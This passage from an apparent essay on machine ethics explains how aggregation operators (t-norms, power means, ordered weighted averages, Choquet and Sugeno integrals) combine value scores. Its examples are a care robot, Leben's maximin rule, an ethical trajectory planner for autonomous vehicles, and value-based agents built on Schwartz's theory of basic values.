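A conjunctive operator works like "and". In moral terms, an action is right only if it satisfies every duty, and no success makes up for a failure. The product belongs to a family called t-norms, which are symmetric, give the same result however the scores are grouped, and ignore any score of 1. The product makes most sense when the scores are probabilities. If 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 were the probabilities that monitoring respects each of three duties, and these were independent, the probability that it respects all three would be 0.072.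 Without independence, that probability would be between 0 and 0.1, according to formulas given by Grabisch and colleagues. The upper limit is the minimum of the scores, and the lower limit is another t-norm, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, which adds up n scores, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result by 0. The Łukasiewicz t-norm cannot rank the three options here because it gives them all 0.

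A disjunctive operator works like "or", so one good enough reason justifies an action. Like the maximum, it is too permissive for the care robot, but it can be strict if the designers score harms instead of merits. Every operator A has a dual, 1 − A(1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ), and the dual of a conjunctive operator is disjunctive. Ranking options from highest to lowest by their lowest merit is therefore the same as ranking them from lowest to highest by their greatest harm. A designer who switches from merits to harms but keeps the same formula can turn a strict rule into a permissive one, or the reverse.

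Uninorms, the best-known mixed operators, have a neutral score strictly between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 in the table's example. Scores above 0.5 count as reasons for an action and scores below it as reasons against, and reasons on the same side strengthen each other. The calculation converts each score x into odds, x/(1 − x), multiplies the odds and converts the product back into a score. Monitor's odds are 9, 4 and 1/9, which multiply to 4, or a score of 0.8. Remind's three weakly favourable scores combine to give 0.646, which is higher than any of them alone.

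This may suit evidence better than values. Call's perfect health score has infinite odds, so its result would stay at 1 even if its privacy score fell to 0.001. If the privacy score were exactly 0, the result would drop to 0 by convention. Grabisch and colleagues point out that no uninorm is continuous, so choosing another one would still leave a jump somewhere.

Another mixed family, the gamma operators of Zimmermann and Zysno, has an explicit setting for compensation. It combines the product and the probabilistic sum:

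Γ = P^(1 − γ) × (1 − Q)^γ

When γ is 0, the operator is the product of the scores, and when γ is 1, it is their probabilistic sum. The care robot reminds the patient if γ is below about 0.77 and calls the doctor above that. It never monitors, because Monitor scores lower than Call at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, and therefore at every value in between. The operator has been used in car control, but it isn't idempotent, so combining equal scores can give a different score. With γ at 0.5, three scores of 0.55 become 0.39.

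Designers who want idempotence need the averaging class, whose two extremes are the minimum and the maximum.

### Power means and quasi-arithmetic means

The power mean covers the range between those extremes with one number, the exponent p:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The result approaches the minimum score as p falls without limit, and the maximum as p grows without limit. Unless all the scores are equal, a higher p gives a higher result.

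| p | Name | Monitor | Call | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.243 | 0.439 | 0.55 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.416 | 0.493 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.55 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The robot reminds the patient when p is below about 0.68, monitors when p is between 0.68 and about 4.25, and calls the doctor when p is higher.

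The exponent p sets how the trade-off between values changes as their scores become unequal. Under the arithmetic mean, a small gain in Monitor's privacy score raises the result as much as an equal gain in its health score. Under the geometric mean, the privacy gain raises the result nine times as much as the health gain, because Monitor's health score is nine times its privacy score. Under the harmonic mean, the factor is 81. Under both of these means, a gain in the better score can still offset a loss in the worse one, but the gain needed rises steeply as the worse score falls. If p is 0 or less, a single score of 0 makes the result 0, and no gain in the other scores can offset it.

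Power means belong to a larger class, the quasi-arithmetic means. To calculate one, apply a function f to each score, take the ordinary mean and then undo f:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n)

A quasi-arithmetic mean applies a function f to each score, takes the arithmetic mean of the results, and then applies the inverse of f. If f(x) = x, this gives the arithmetic mean, and if f(x) = log x, it gives the geometric mean. Marichal sets out a theorem that Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved independently. It states that a rule for averaging any number of scores has this form, with f continuous and always rising or always falling, exactly when the rule is symmetric, continuous, strictly increasing, idempotent and decomposable. Strictly increasing means that raising any one score raises the result. Decomposable means that replacing each score in a group by the group's mean leaves the overall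 mean unchanged. János Aczél later showed that a related condition characterises these means for a fixed number of scores, and that dropping symmetry produces the weighted versions.

Decomposability is the condition with moral content. If two pairs of scores for health and autonomy have the same mean, swapping one pair for the other doesn't change the overall score, whatever the score for privacy is. The trade-off between health and autonomy therefore cannot depend on how much privacy the patient has. A designer who thinks it should has a reason to reject the whole class. The minimum is outside the class for a different reason, which is that raising a score that isn't the lowest leaves the minimum unchanged.

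For an increasing f, ranking options by a quasi-arithmetic mean is the same as ranking them by the sum f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ), because undoing f doesn't change their order. The designers are in effect rescoring each value and adding up the results. If f is the square root, the options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) have totals of 1, 1 and 1.26, so the balanced option ranks first. No weighted mean of the original scores can rank it first, but rescoring them with a curved f makes this possible.

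Nagumo proved that the arithmetic mean is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that is meaningful when all the scores share an interval scale. The other power means, including the geometric mean (p = 0), therefore need a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Designers who set p to 0 to protect privacy must be able to say what counts as having no privacy at all.

### Weights attached to rank

The ordered weighted average (OWA) limits compensation without needing a true zero. Ronald Yager introduced it in 1988. It sorts an option's scores from best to worst, multiplies each by the weight for its rank, and adds up:

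OWA = w₁ × best + w₂ × second best + … + wₙ × worst

The weights in an ordered weighted average (OWA) are never negative and add up to 1. They are listed here from the best score to the worst, though some writers, including Marichal, use the reverse order. With three scores, weights of (1, 0, 0) give the maximum, (0, 0, 1) the minimum, (0, 1, 0) the median, and equal weights the arithmetic mean. An OWA preserves the ranking of options on an interval scale, as the arithmetic mean does. It also requires comparable levels, like the minimum, because the weights depend on which score is worst.

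With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 the care robot's results are:

- Monitor: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.40
- Call: 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- Remind: 0.55

These are the same as the lowest scores that the options had when each value's weight could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, because giving the largest weight to the worst score produces the lowest total that any arrangement of those weights allows. An analyst can therefore use the same OWA for two different reasons, a dislike of imbalance or caution about unknown weights.

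According to the survey *Ordered weighted averaging operators 1988–2014*, Yager later stressed the weights' role in introducing the decision maker's attitude. The usual measure of that attitude is orness, the operator's closeness to "or", which people also read as a degree of optimism. For three scores it is w₁ + w₂/2. In general:

orness = ((n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁)/(n − 1)

The maximum has an orness of 1, the arithmetic mean 0.5 and the minimum 0. The weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have an orness of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so they are moderately pessimistic.

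Orness alone doesn't determine the robot's choice. With equal weights, the orness is 0.5 and the robot chooses Monitor. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same orness but give the middle score no weight. Monitor then scores 0.5, Call 0.65 and Remind 0.55, so the robot calls the doctor. Designers who ask a committee how optimistic the robot should be will need to ask another question to set the weights.

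People who give absolute priority to the worst score still need a way to break ties. The minimum treats (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.9) as equal, although the second is equal on one criterion and better on the other two. Leximin corrects this by comparing the worst scores, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on. It ranks Remind first, Call second and Monitor last. Marichal classes leximin as a ranking procedure rather than an aggregation operator, because it orders options without giving them numbers.

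If scores come only in fixed steps, an OWA can reproduce leximin. The care robot's scores are all multiples of 0.05, so with weights of 1/463, 21/463 and 441/463, from best score to worst, a gain of 0.05 in the worst score outweighs any possible loss in the other two. The orness is about 0.025. Over 95 per cent of the weight goes to the worst score, which shows how extreme leximin is.

### One patient or several people

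The care robot's scores all concern one patient. Suppose the three columns instead stood for three people, and each score measured how well that person fared. Every operator would return the same numbers, but the reasons for choosing an operator would differ. A patient who gives up privacy for health bears the loss and enjoys the gain, and can say whether the exchange is worth it. When one person loses and another gains, the gain does not compensate the person who lost. John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on these grounds, arguing that it treats trade-offs between members of a society like trade-offs among one person's own interests.

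Utilitarians accept full compensation between people, because they count a given improvement in someone's life equally whoever gets it. John Harsanyi argued for this by imagining someone who must choose a society while having an equal chance of becoming anyone in it. He argued that a rational person in that position would maximise expected utility and so choose the society with the highest average utility. Utilitarians also point out that their view already favours the poor in most practical cases. A loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for a full one, and the scores already reflect this, so applying a curved f to them would count the same fact twice.

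Prioritarians reply that a score measures how well off a person is, but not how much it matters morally to make them better off. Derek Parfit described the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Mathematically, this is a sum of f(xᵢ), where f rises ever more slowly, as in a power mean with p below 1. Egalitarians hold instead that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. An OWA with larger weights on the worse ranks fits this view better, because a person's weight depends on their position relative to others.

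The two views can disagree about people whom a decision doesn't affect. Suppose Ann and Ben will score either 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.4 and 0.5, while Carl's score is the same in both cases. The OWA with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives these results:

| Carl's score | Ann 0.3, Ben 0.7 | Ann 0.4, Ben 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Ann's small gain outweighs Ben's larger loss if Carl is well off, because Ann is then the worst off of the three. If Carl is badly off, Ann is not the worst off, and Ben's loss outweighs her gain. No sum of f(xᵢ) can rank the two options differently depending on how well off Carl is, because he contributes the same amount to both totals. A prioritarian will find it odd that Carl matters here, but an egalitarian thinks Ann's position is bad partly because of how it compares with Carl's.

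Egalitarianism also faces the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, harming the better off without helping anyone makes the outcome better in one respect. Such harm can raise the overall score under a formula that subtracts a large enough penalty for inequality, but not under an aggregation operator, whose result by definition never rises when scores fall.

I think the case for limiting compensation is stronger between people than within one life. If the scores come from a patient's own judgements of how satisfactory each level is, and the weights come from that patient's answers about swings, then adding a penalty for imbalance overrides the patient unless the patient also dislikes imbalance. Designers can check this by asking whether the patient would prefer an even set of scores to an uneven one with a higher total. When the scores belong to different people, there is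 no single person to ask, and the worst off still have a complaint even if the average is high.

A machine that affects several people in several respects has to combine scores both across respects and across people, and the order can matter. Suppose an option gives Ann 1 for health and 0 for privacy, and gives Ben the reverse. Averaging each person's scores and then taking the lower result gives 0.5. Taking the lower score in each respect and then averaging gives 0. The first order would suit someone who accepts compensation within one person's scores but not between people, because it lets Ann's health make up for her lack of privacy but doesn't let Ben's high scores make up for Ann's low ones. Cutello and Montero (1995), in *Information and aggregation*, studied such hierarchies, in which one operator's results feed into another, and claimed ethical as well as rational support for them.

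### Leben's maximin rule for robots

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues that autonomous machines should follow the maximin principle, which selects the action with the highest minimum value. He applies it to vehicles, care machines and weapons. On his account, human moral intuitions evolved to enforce cooperation among self-interested organisms, and moral theories are attempts to clarify and generalise those intuitions. He therefore judges moral theories by how well they solve the problem of cooperation. He concludes that Rawls's contractarianism solves it best and leads to maximin.

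A game illustrates his claim that rival principles can lead to uncooperative results. Two people get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 7 and the victim 0. Exploitation gives a total of 7 and cooperation a total of 6, so a utilitarian rule favours exploitation, while maximin favours cooperation. If the exploiter got only 5, both rules would favour cooperation, so the case against utilitarianism depends on the payoffs.

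Leben also wants a rule that gives a definite answer in the hardest dilemmas. He warns against building robots from a sample of different moral intuitions and principles, because nothing would settle conflicts between those principles and intuitions. He doubts that machines can simply learn ethics from people, since they would also learn human prejudices.

One objection is that even if moral intuitions evolved to support cooperation, it doesn't follow that cooperation is all that matters morally. People who have little to offer others may fare badly under a rule designed to support cooperation. The aim of cooperation also doesn't clearly favor maximin over other rules. John Nash's theory of bargaining selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, which for a fixed number of parties gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. If two parties can gain either 0.4 each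 or 0.35 and 0.9, Nash's rule selects the second agreement and maximin selects the first. It is hard to see why self-interested parties would have to agree on the first.

Harsanyi attacked maximin with a medical case. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin favours the patient with cancer, who is worse off either way, and Harsanyi thought this plainly wrong. Rawls wrote in 1974 that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of patients. Leben can answer that his own argument rests on cooperation and not on Rawls's authority, but he still needs to explain why a rule for institutions should also govern a single medical decision.

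### A vehicle planner that combines several principles

Self-driving vehicles distribute risk between people even when no crash is imminent. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, gives the example of deciding how much distance to keep from others on the road. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines several principles in one formula, which is the approach Leben warns against.

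At each time step the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and the planner uses the highest value along the path. A neural network predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate, from 0 to 1, comes from a statistical model fitted to American crash data and depends on mass, speed, and the angle and area of impact. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles and ignores age and sex. The planner prefers paths below a maximum acceptable risk, and among the best available class of paths it picks the one with the lowest cost. In normal driving the cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination. The part that concerns risk is:

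J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the Bayes or utilitarian term, is the average risk over all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility term, adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for it.

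The published formula prints J_B again in the last place, but the explanation makes clear that J_R is meant.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. The scenarios covered towns, countryside and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested, and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

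They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish one did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The harm in simulated accidents followed broadly the same pattern, except that the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

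The comparison shows that counting other people's risk helps them, but not that the equality and maximin terms help, because a planner that used only the average risk would also count everyone's risk. Running such a planner through the same scenarios would separate the two effects.

With equal weights, the formula also allows levelling down. Suppose two paths have the same greatest possible harm, but one exposes two people to risks of 0.02 and 0.01, while the other exposes both to 0.02. The average and equality terms add up to 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025 for the first path and 0.02 + 0 = 0.02 for the second. The second total is lower, so the planner ranks that path higher, although it is more dangerous for one person and no safer for the other. To prevent this, the equality weight must be at most half the Bayes weight.

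The responsibility term, J_R, has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that raising a responsible person's risk never lowers the planner's cost. But the published J_R is a sum, while the Bayes term, J_B, is an average. With three road users, J_B multiplies each person's risk by one third, so the risk of anyone whose responsibility is above one third has a negative factor overall. The planner would then lower its cost by endangering that person. Dividing J_R by the number of road users, which is probably what they intended, solves the problem.

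Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either, because the maximin term measures harm without its probability, while the others measure risk. If a collision has a probability of 0.01 and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.005, but the maximin term is 0.25 even with γ at 2. This term also differs from Rawls's principle because it depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, rather than on the prospects of the worst-off people.

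*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) cites a commentary which argues that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other in some scenarios. Conflict alone isn't a defect, since principles that never conflicted wouldn't need weights, but it means that much of the moral judgement lies in choosing the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to future user studies and a social consensus among road users. The paper also points out that most planners estimate risk only from what the vehicle knows, or assume that the risk looks the same to everyone. A cyclist who hasn't seen the car may face a risk that the car's own estimate misses, and no choice of operator can correct for that.

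## Allowing for values that overlap or reinforce one another

Suppose the care robot's designers split privacy into two criteria, the amount of data that leaves the room and the number of people who see it, and each option scores the same on both. If each of the four criteria has a weight of a quarter, Monitor scores 0.475, Call 0.525 and Remind 0.55. This reverses the ranking under three equal weights, although the options are the same. A weighted mean includes a consideration once for every criterion that measures it, so listing privacy twice doubles its weight relative to each of the other criteria.

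Halving the weights corrects for an exact duplicate, but most overlaps are partial. Autonomy and privacy overlap because people want privacy partly to control who knows what about them, yet a patient can have one without the other. Suppose that for a patient who has neither, gaining either one alone is worth 0.35 and gaining both is worth 0.45. Weights of 0.35 each would give the pair a value of 0.70, which is too high, while weights of 0.225 each would give the right value for the pair but too low a value for either one alone.

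Grabisch and Labreuche give an example from university admissions. A director chooses students for a management course by their marks out of 20 in mathematics, statistics and languages. Two applicants have 16 in mathematics. One has 13 in statistics and 7 in languages, and the other has 11 and 9. The director prefers the better linguist, because someone good at mathematics is usually good at statistics too, so the statistics mark adds little. Two more applicants match the first two in statistics and languages but have only 6 in mathematics. The director prefers the better statistician of these two, because the course needs some scientific ability. The first preference requires languages to weigh more than statistics, and the second requires the reverse, so no weighted mean fits both. Rescoring each subject before adding doesn't help, because the mathematics mark adds the same amount to both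 applicants' totals in each comparison.

### Weights for sets of values

A capacity, also called a fuzzy measure, gives a weight to every set of criteria. If N is the set of all the criteria, a capacity μ must satisfy three conditions:

- μ(∅) = 0, so the empty set has no weight.
- μ(N) = 1.
- If every criterion in S is also in T, then μ(S) ≤ μ(T), so adding a criterion never lowers the weight.

The weight μ(S) is the overall score of an option that is perfect on every criterion in S and completely unacceptable on the rest. The designers of the care robot might settle on these weights:

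| Set of values | Weight | Sum of the separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Autonomy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Privacy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Autonomy and privacy | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Health and autonomy | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Health and privacy | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Autonomy and privacy overlap, so together they have less weight than the sum of their separate weights. Health reinforces each of the other values, perhaps because a healthy patient can make more use of autonomy or privacy. In a weighted mean, the last two columns would be equal in every row.

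### The Choquet integral

A capacity directly scores only options that are perfect or unacceptable on each criterion. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, extends it to scores in between by cutting an option into layers. Monitor scores 0.9 for health, 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for privacy. Up to a level of 0.1, it satisfies all three criteria. From 0.1 to 0.8 it satisfies only health and autonomy, and from 0.8 to 0.9 only health. Multiplying the height of each layer by the weight of the criteria in it gives

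0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.735

In general, arrange the scores from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, set x₍₀₎ = 0, and let Sᵢ be the set of criteria whose scores are in positions i to n. Then

C(x) = (x₍₁₎ − x₍₀₎)μ(S₁) + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎)μ(S₂) + … + (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Sₙ)

Call gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.625, and Remind gets 0.55, so the robot monitors the patient. The formula sorts scores from different criteria into one order, so the scores must be comparable across criteria, as they must be for the minimum.

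The Choquet integral can also reproduce the director's preferences. It does so if mathematics and statistics have a weight of 0.4 each, languages 0.3, mathematics and statistics together 0.5, mathematics and languages together 0.8, and statistics and languages together 0.7. Among the applicants with 16 in mathematics, the linguist then scores 12 and the statistician 11.2. Among those with 6 in mathematics, the statistician scores 9.1 and the linguist 8.9.

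Several operators already described are special cases of the Choquet integral. It is a weighted mean if the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights, and an ordered weighted average if the weight depends only on how many criteria the set contains. Timonin points out that if the capacity is convex, meaning that a criterion adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one, the Choquet integral is the lowest weighted mean that an option can get from a certain set of weights. The ordered weighted average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 is an example. The capacity in the table isn't convex, because privacy adds 0.35 to the weight of the empty set but only 0.10 to the weight of autonomy.

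### Importance and interaction

With seven weights for three values, it is no longer obvious how important any one value is. Autonomy adds 0.35 when it comes first, 0.45 after health, 0.10 after privacy and 0.15 after both. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, averages these contributions over every order in which the criteria could arrive:

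φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [μ(S ∪ {i}) − μ(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of criteria in S. Weighting autonomy's four contributions by their probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives it a Shapley value of 0.258. Privacy has the same value and health has 0.483. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the weight of the whole set, interchangeable criteria get equal values, a criterion that never adds anything gets 0, and adding two capacities adds their values.

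The interaction index measures how far two criteria overlap or reinforce each other:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [μ(S ∪ {i, j}) − μ(S ∪ {i}) − μ(S ∪ {j}) + μ(S)]

Here S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The last bracket compares what the two criteria contribute jointly with what they contribute separately. For autonomy and privacy, the bracket equals 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.35 + 0 = −0.25 without health and 1 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.4 = −0.30 with health. The index is the average of these two values, −0.275, and its negative sign indicates overlap. Health has an index of +0.075 with each of the others.

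A weighted mean that uses the Shapley values as its weights does not reproduce the Choquet integral's results. It scores Monitor 0.668 and Call 0.664, almost a tie, whereas the Choquet integral puts Monitor ahead by 0.11. The weighted mean gives autonomy and privacy 0.258 each whatever the scores are, while the Choquet integral's weights depend on the order of the scores. Health is the highest score in both Monitor and Call, so the Choquet integral gives 0.40 to health, 0.45 to the higher of autonomy and privacy, and 0.15 to the lower. Monitor scores 0.8 and 0.1 on those two values, so it gains from the change. Call scores 0.4 and 0.3, so it gains less, and it loses slightly more from the lower weight on health.

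### Overlapping gains and overlapping losses

This result may not be what the designers wanted. The weights in the table make autonomy or privacy alone nearly as good as both. A patient who has everything therefore loses only 0.15 if either one is removed, but 0.60 if both are. Because the capacity discounts the second gain, the second loss is larger than the first.

Someone who worries about double counting may have the opposite in mind. Calling the doctor without consent violates autonomy and privacy in a single act, and it might seem unfair to charge the robot twice. Suppose the designers keep the table's numbers but use them for losses, so that losing autonomy or privacy costs 0.35 and losing both costs 0.45. They subtract each score from 1 to get a loss and apply the Choquet integral to the losses:

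- Monitor: losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 0.39.
- Call: losses of 0, 0.7 and 0.6 combine to 0.305.
- Remind: three losses of 0.45 combine to 0.45.

Call now has the smallest loss, so the robot calls the doctor. The Shapley values are the same as before, and only the signs of the pairwise interactions have changed. Designers therefore need to say whether two values overlap and also whether having one makes the other less necessary, or losing one makes the loss of the other less serious.

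### When the scores are only grades

The Choquet integral multiplies weights by differences between scores, so it has no clear meaning if the scores are grades that carry only an order. The Sugeno integral, which Michio Sugeno introduced in the 1970s, uses the same sets Sᵢ but replaces multiplication by the minimum and addition by the maximum:

S(x) = max over i of min(x₍ᵢ₎, μ(Sᵢ))

The result is the highest level t such that the criteria scoring at least t have a combined weight of at least t. Monitor gets 0.8, because health and autonomy both score at least 0.8 and have a combined weight of 0.85. Remind gets 0.55 and Call gets 0.4. The robot still monitors, but reminding now ranks second and calling last.

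The Sugeno integral compares scores with weights, so both must be on the same scale. If the designers relabelled the scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.55 as 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which keeps their order, but left the weights alone, Remind would get 0.3 and Call would still get 0.4. To set a common scale, someone would have to judge whether a moderate level of privacy is higher or lower than the importance of health, which is a strange question. Many differences in scores also have no effect on the result. For example, Call would get 0.4 even if its health score fell from 1.0 to 0.4.

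The problem of a shared scale disappears if every weight is 0 or 1. Timonin cites a theorem by Murofushi and Sugeno that the Choquet integral reduces to a combination of minimums and maximums exactly when the capacity takes only these two values. For example, the designers could give a weight of 1 to health with autonomy, to health with privacy and to all three, and 0 to every other set. The result is min(health, max(autonomy, privacy)), or "health, and at least one of autonomy and privacy". This rule also gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.55, and its ranking stays the same if the designers relabel the scores in the same way for all the criteria.

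### The conditions that single out the Choquet integral

Many formulas could extend a capacity to intermediate scores, so designers need a reason to choose this one. Labreuche and Grabisch prove that an operator F, built from a capacity, is the Choquet integral if and only if it satisfies four conditions:

1. Increasingness: raising a score never lowers the result.
2. Proper weighting: an option that scores 1 on the criteria in S and 0 on the rest gets μ(S).
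3. Weak stability: if an option scores α + β on the criteria in S and β on the rest, with α > 0, it gets αμ(S) + β.
4. Linearity in the capacity: if one capacity is a weighted sum of two others, its results are the same weighted sum of their results.

Weak stability reflects the use of an interval scale, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary. It rules out a rival formula that multiplies scores together. If two criteria count only in combination, so that each alone has a weight of 0, that formula gives the product of their scores. An option that scores 0.5 on both would get 0.25, but weak stability and increasingness require 0.5.

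Linearity is the most debatable condition. Labreuche and Grabisch motivate it with two decision makers who agree to average their capacities, where it seems reasonable to average the overall scores too. They concede that their questions about preferences establish linearity only for options with two levels of score. Monitor and Call each have three levels, so the exact results for these options depend on linearity.

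The robot's decision, however, is the same under any operator that meets the first three conditions with these weights. Monitor is at least as good as an option with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and no better than one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Each comparison option has only two distinct scores, so the first three conditions fix their results at 0.695 and 0.78, and Monitor's result must lie within that range. The same method puts Call between 0.58 and 0.64 and Remind at exactly 0.55, so Monitor ranks first, Call second and Remind last.

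### Ten values on a circle

A capacity on n criteria assigns a weight to each of the 2ⁿ sets of criteria. The definition fixes only two of these weights, which leaves 6 to set for three values and 1,022 for ten. Labreuche and Grabisch estimate that deriving the weights directly takes roughly 4ⁿ questions, which is about a million for ten values. Each question compares options that are perfect on some criteria and unacceptable on the others.

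The usual simplification is to let only pairs of values interact. Ten values then need 54 numbers, one for each value and one for each of the 45 pairs, minus one because the total weight must be 1. The Choquet integral becomes the weighted mean with Shapley values as weights, minus the sum of ½Iᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs. For the care robot, this would give Monitor 0.730 and Call 0.629, close to the full results, because the three-way interaction in its capacity is small.

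A psychological theory can reduce the work further by predicting which pairs interact. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle by whether pursuing one tends to fit or conflict with pursuing another. The circle has four wedges, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

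*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure in a model for software agents. A capacity represents how important each value and set of values is to the agent, including how the values interact. The Choquet integral combines the capacity with how far an action promotes each value to measure how well the action aligns with the agent's value system. The paper illustrates the model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose in each round between cooperating and exploiting each other, as in Leben's game. Such a game can show how an agent's values affect its choices, but it provides no independent standard for which choices are right.

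*On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the same researchers' companion model to Schwartz's later list of 19 values and gives a formula for the capacity. The weight of a set is the sum of its members' importances plus, for each pair, an interaction coefficient multiplied by both importances. The coefficient is −0.25 for values in the same wedge, 0 for adjacent wedges and +0.25 for opposite wedges. Values on the border between two wedges, such as hedonism, count in both. Dividing by the weight of the full set gives that set a weight of 1. The designers therefore need only 19 importances, whereas an unrestricted capacity on 19 values has 524,286 free numbers.

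Suppose an agent rates the importance of benevolence at 0.8, universalism at 0.8 and achievement at 0.7. One action fully promotes benevolence and universalism, and another fully promotes benevolence and achievement. Simple addition favours the first action by 1.6 to 1.5. Including the interactions changes the scores, before the final division, to 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 for the first action and 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.64 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the second action, although it cares more about universalism than achievement.

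The formula's result depends on the scale on which people state importances, because halving every importance halves the percentage discount even though the values' relative importance stays the same. The discount is also too small to prevent double counting. If benevolence and universalism were two names for one value, the pair should weigh 0.8, but the formula gives 1.44. Adding a value could even lower a set's weight if the importances of the other values in the same wedge added up to more than 4. To avoid this, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez require the parts of any one of the original ten values to have importances that add up to at most 1.

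Their agent can also account for values that an action demotes. It calculates one Choquet integral for the promoted values and another for the demoted ones, and subtracts the second from the first. This misses interactions between a promoted value and a demoted one, such as power and universalism when an action serves one at the other's expense. Grabisch and Labreuche's more general model, the bi-capacity, can represent these interactions by giving a weight to each combination of a promoted set and a demoted set, but it needs even more weights.

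Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested the agent on a simulated British election. They used the language model BERT, with an added layer trained on labelled texts, to estimate which values each party promoted or demoted, based on a summary of the party's ideology. A left-wing agent had an alignment of 0.0727 with Labour and 0.0265 with the Conservatives. A right-wing agent had an alignment of 0.0636 with Labour and 0.0924 with the Conservatives. Of 200 agents with slightly altered versions of these two profiles, 98 per cent voted the same way as the agent they were based on. A second simulation gave 250 agents random preferences consistent with the circle. Those who leaned towards self-transcendence tended to vote Labour, and those who leaned towards self-enhancement tended to vote Conservative.

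These results are weak evidence for the model. The left-wing profile came from known correlations between values and voting, and the right-wing profile assumed the opposite correlations, so the results were largely bound to match political stereotypes. The text analysis found values that the Conservatives demoted but none that Labour demoted, which made agents without a clear ideology more likely to vote Labour. The simulations did not compare the Choquet integral with a weighted mean using the same importances, so they cannot show whether the interactions changed any votes.

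### Whether close values deserve a discount

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez justify the coefficients by what people tend to prefer. Someone who values power probably values achievement too, so the pair should weigh less than the sum of its parts. Few people value both power and universalism highly, so that pair should weigh more than the sum.

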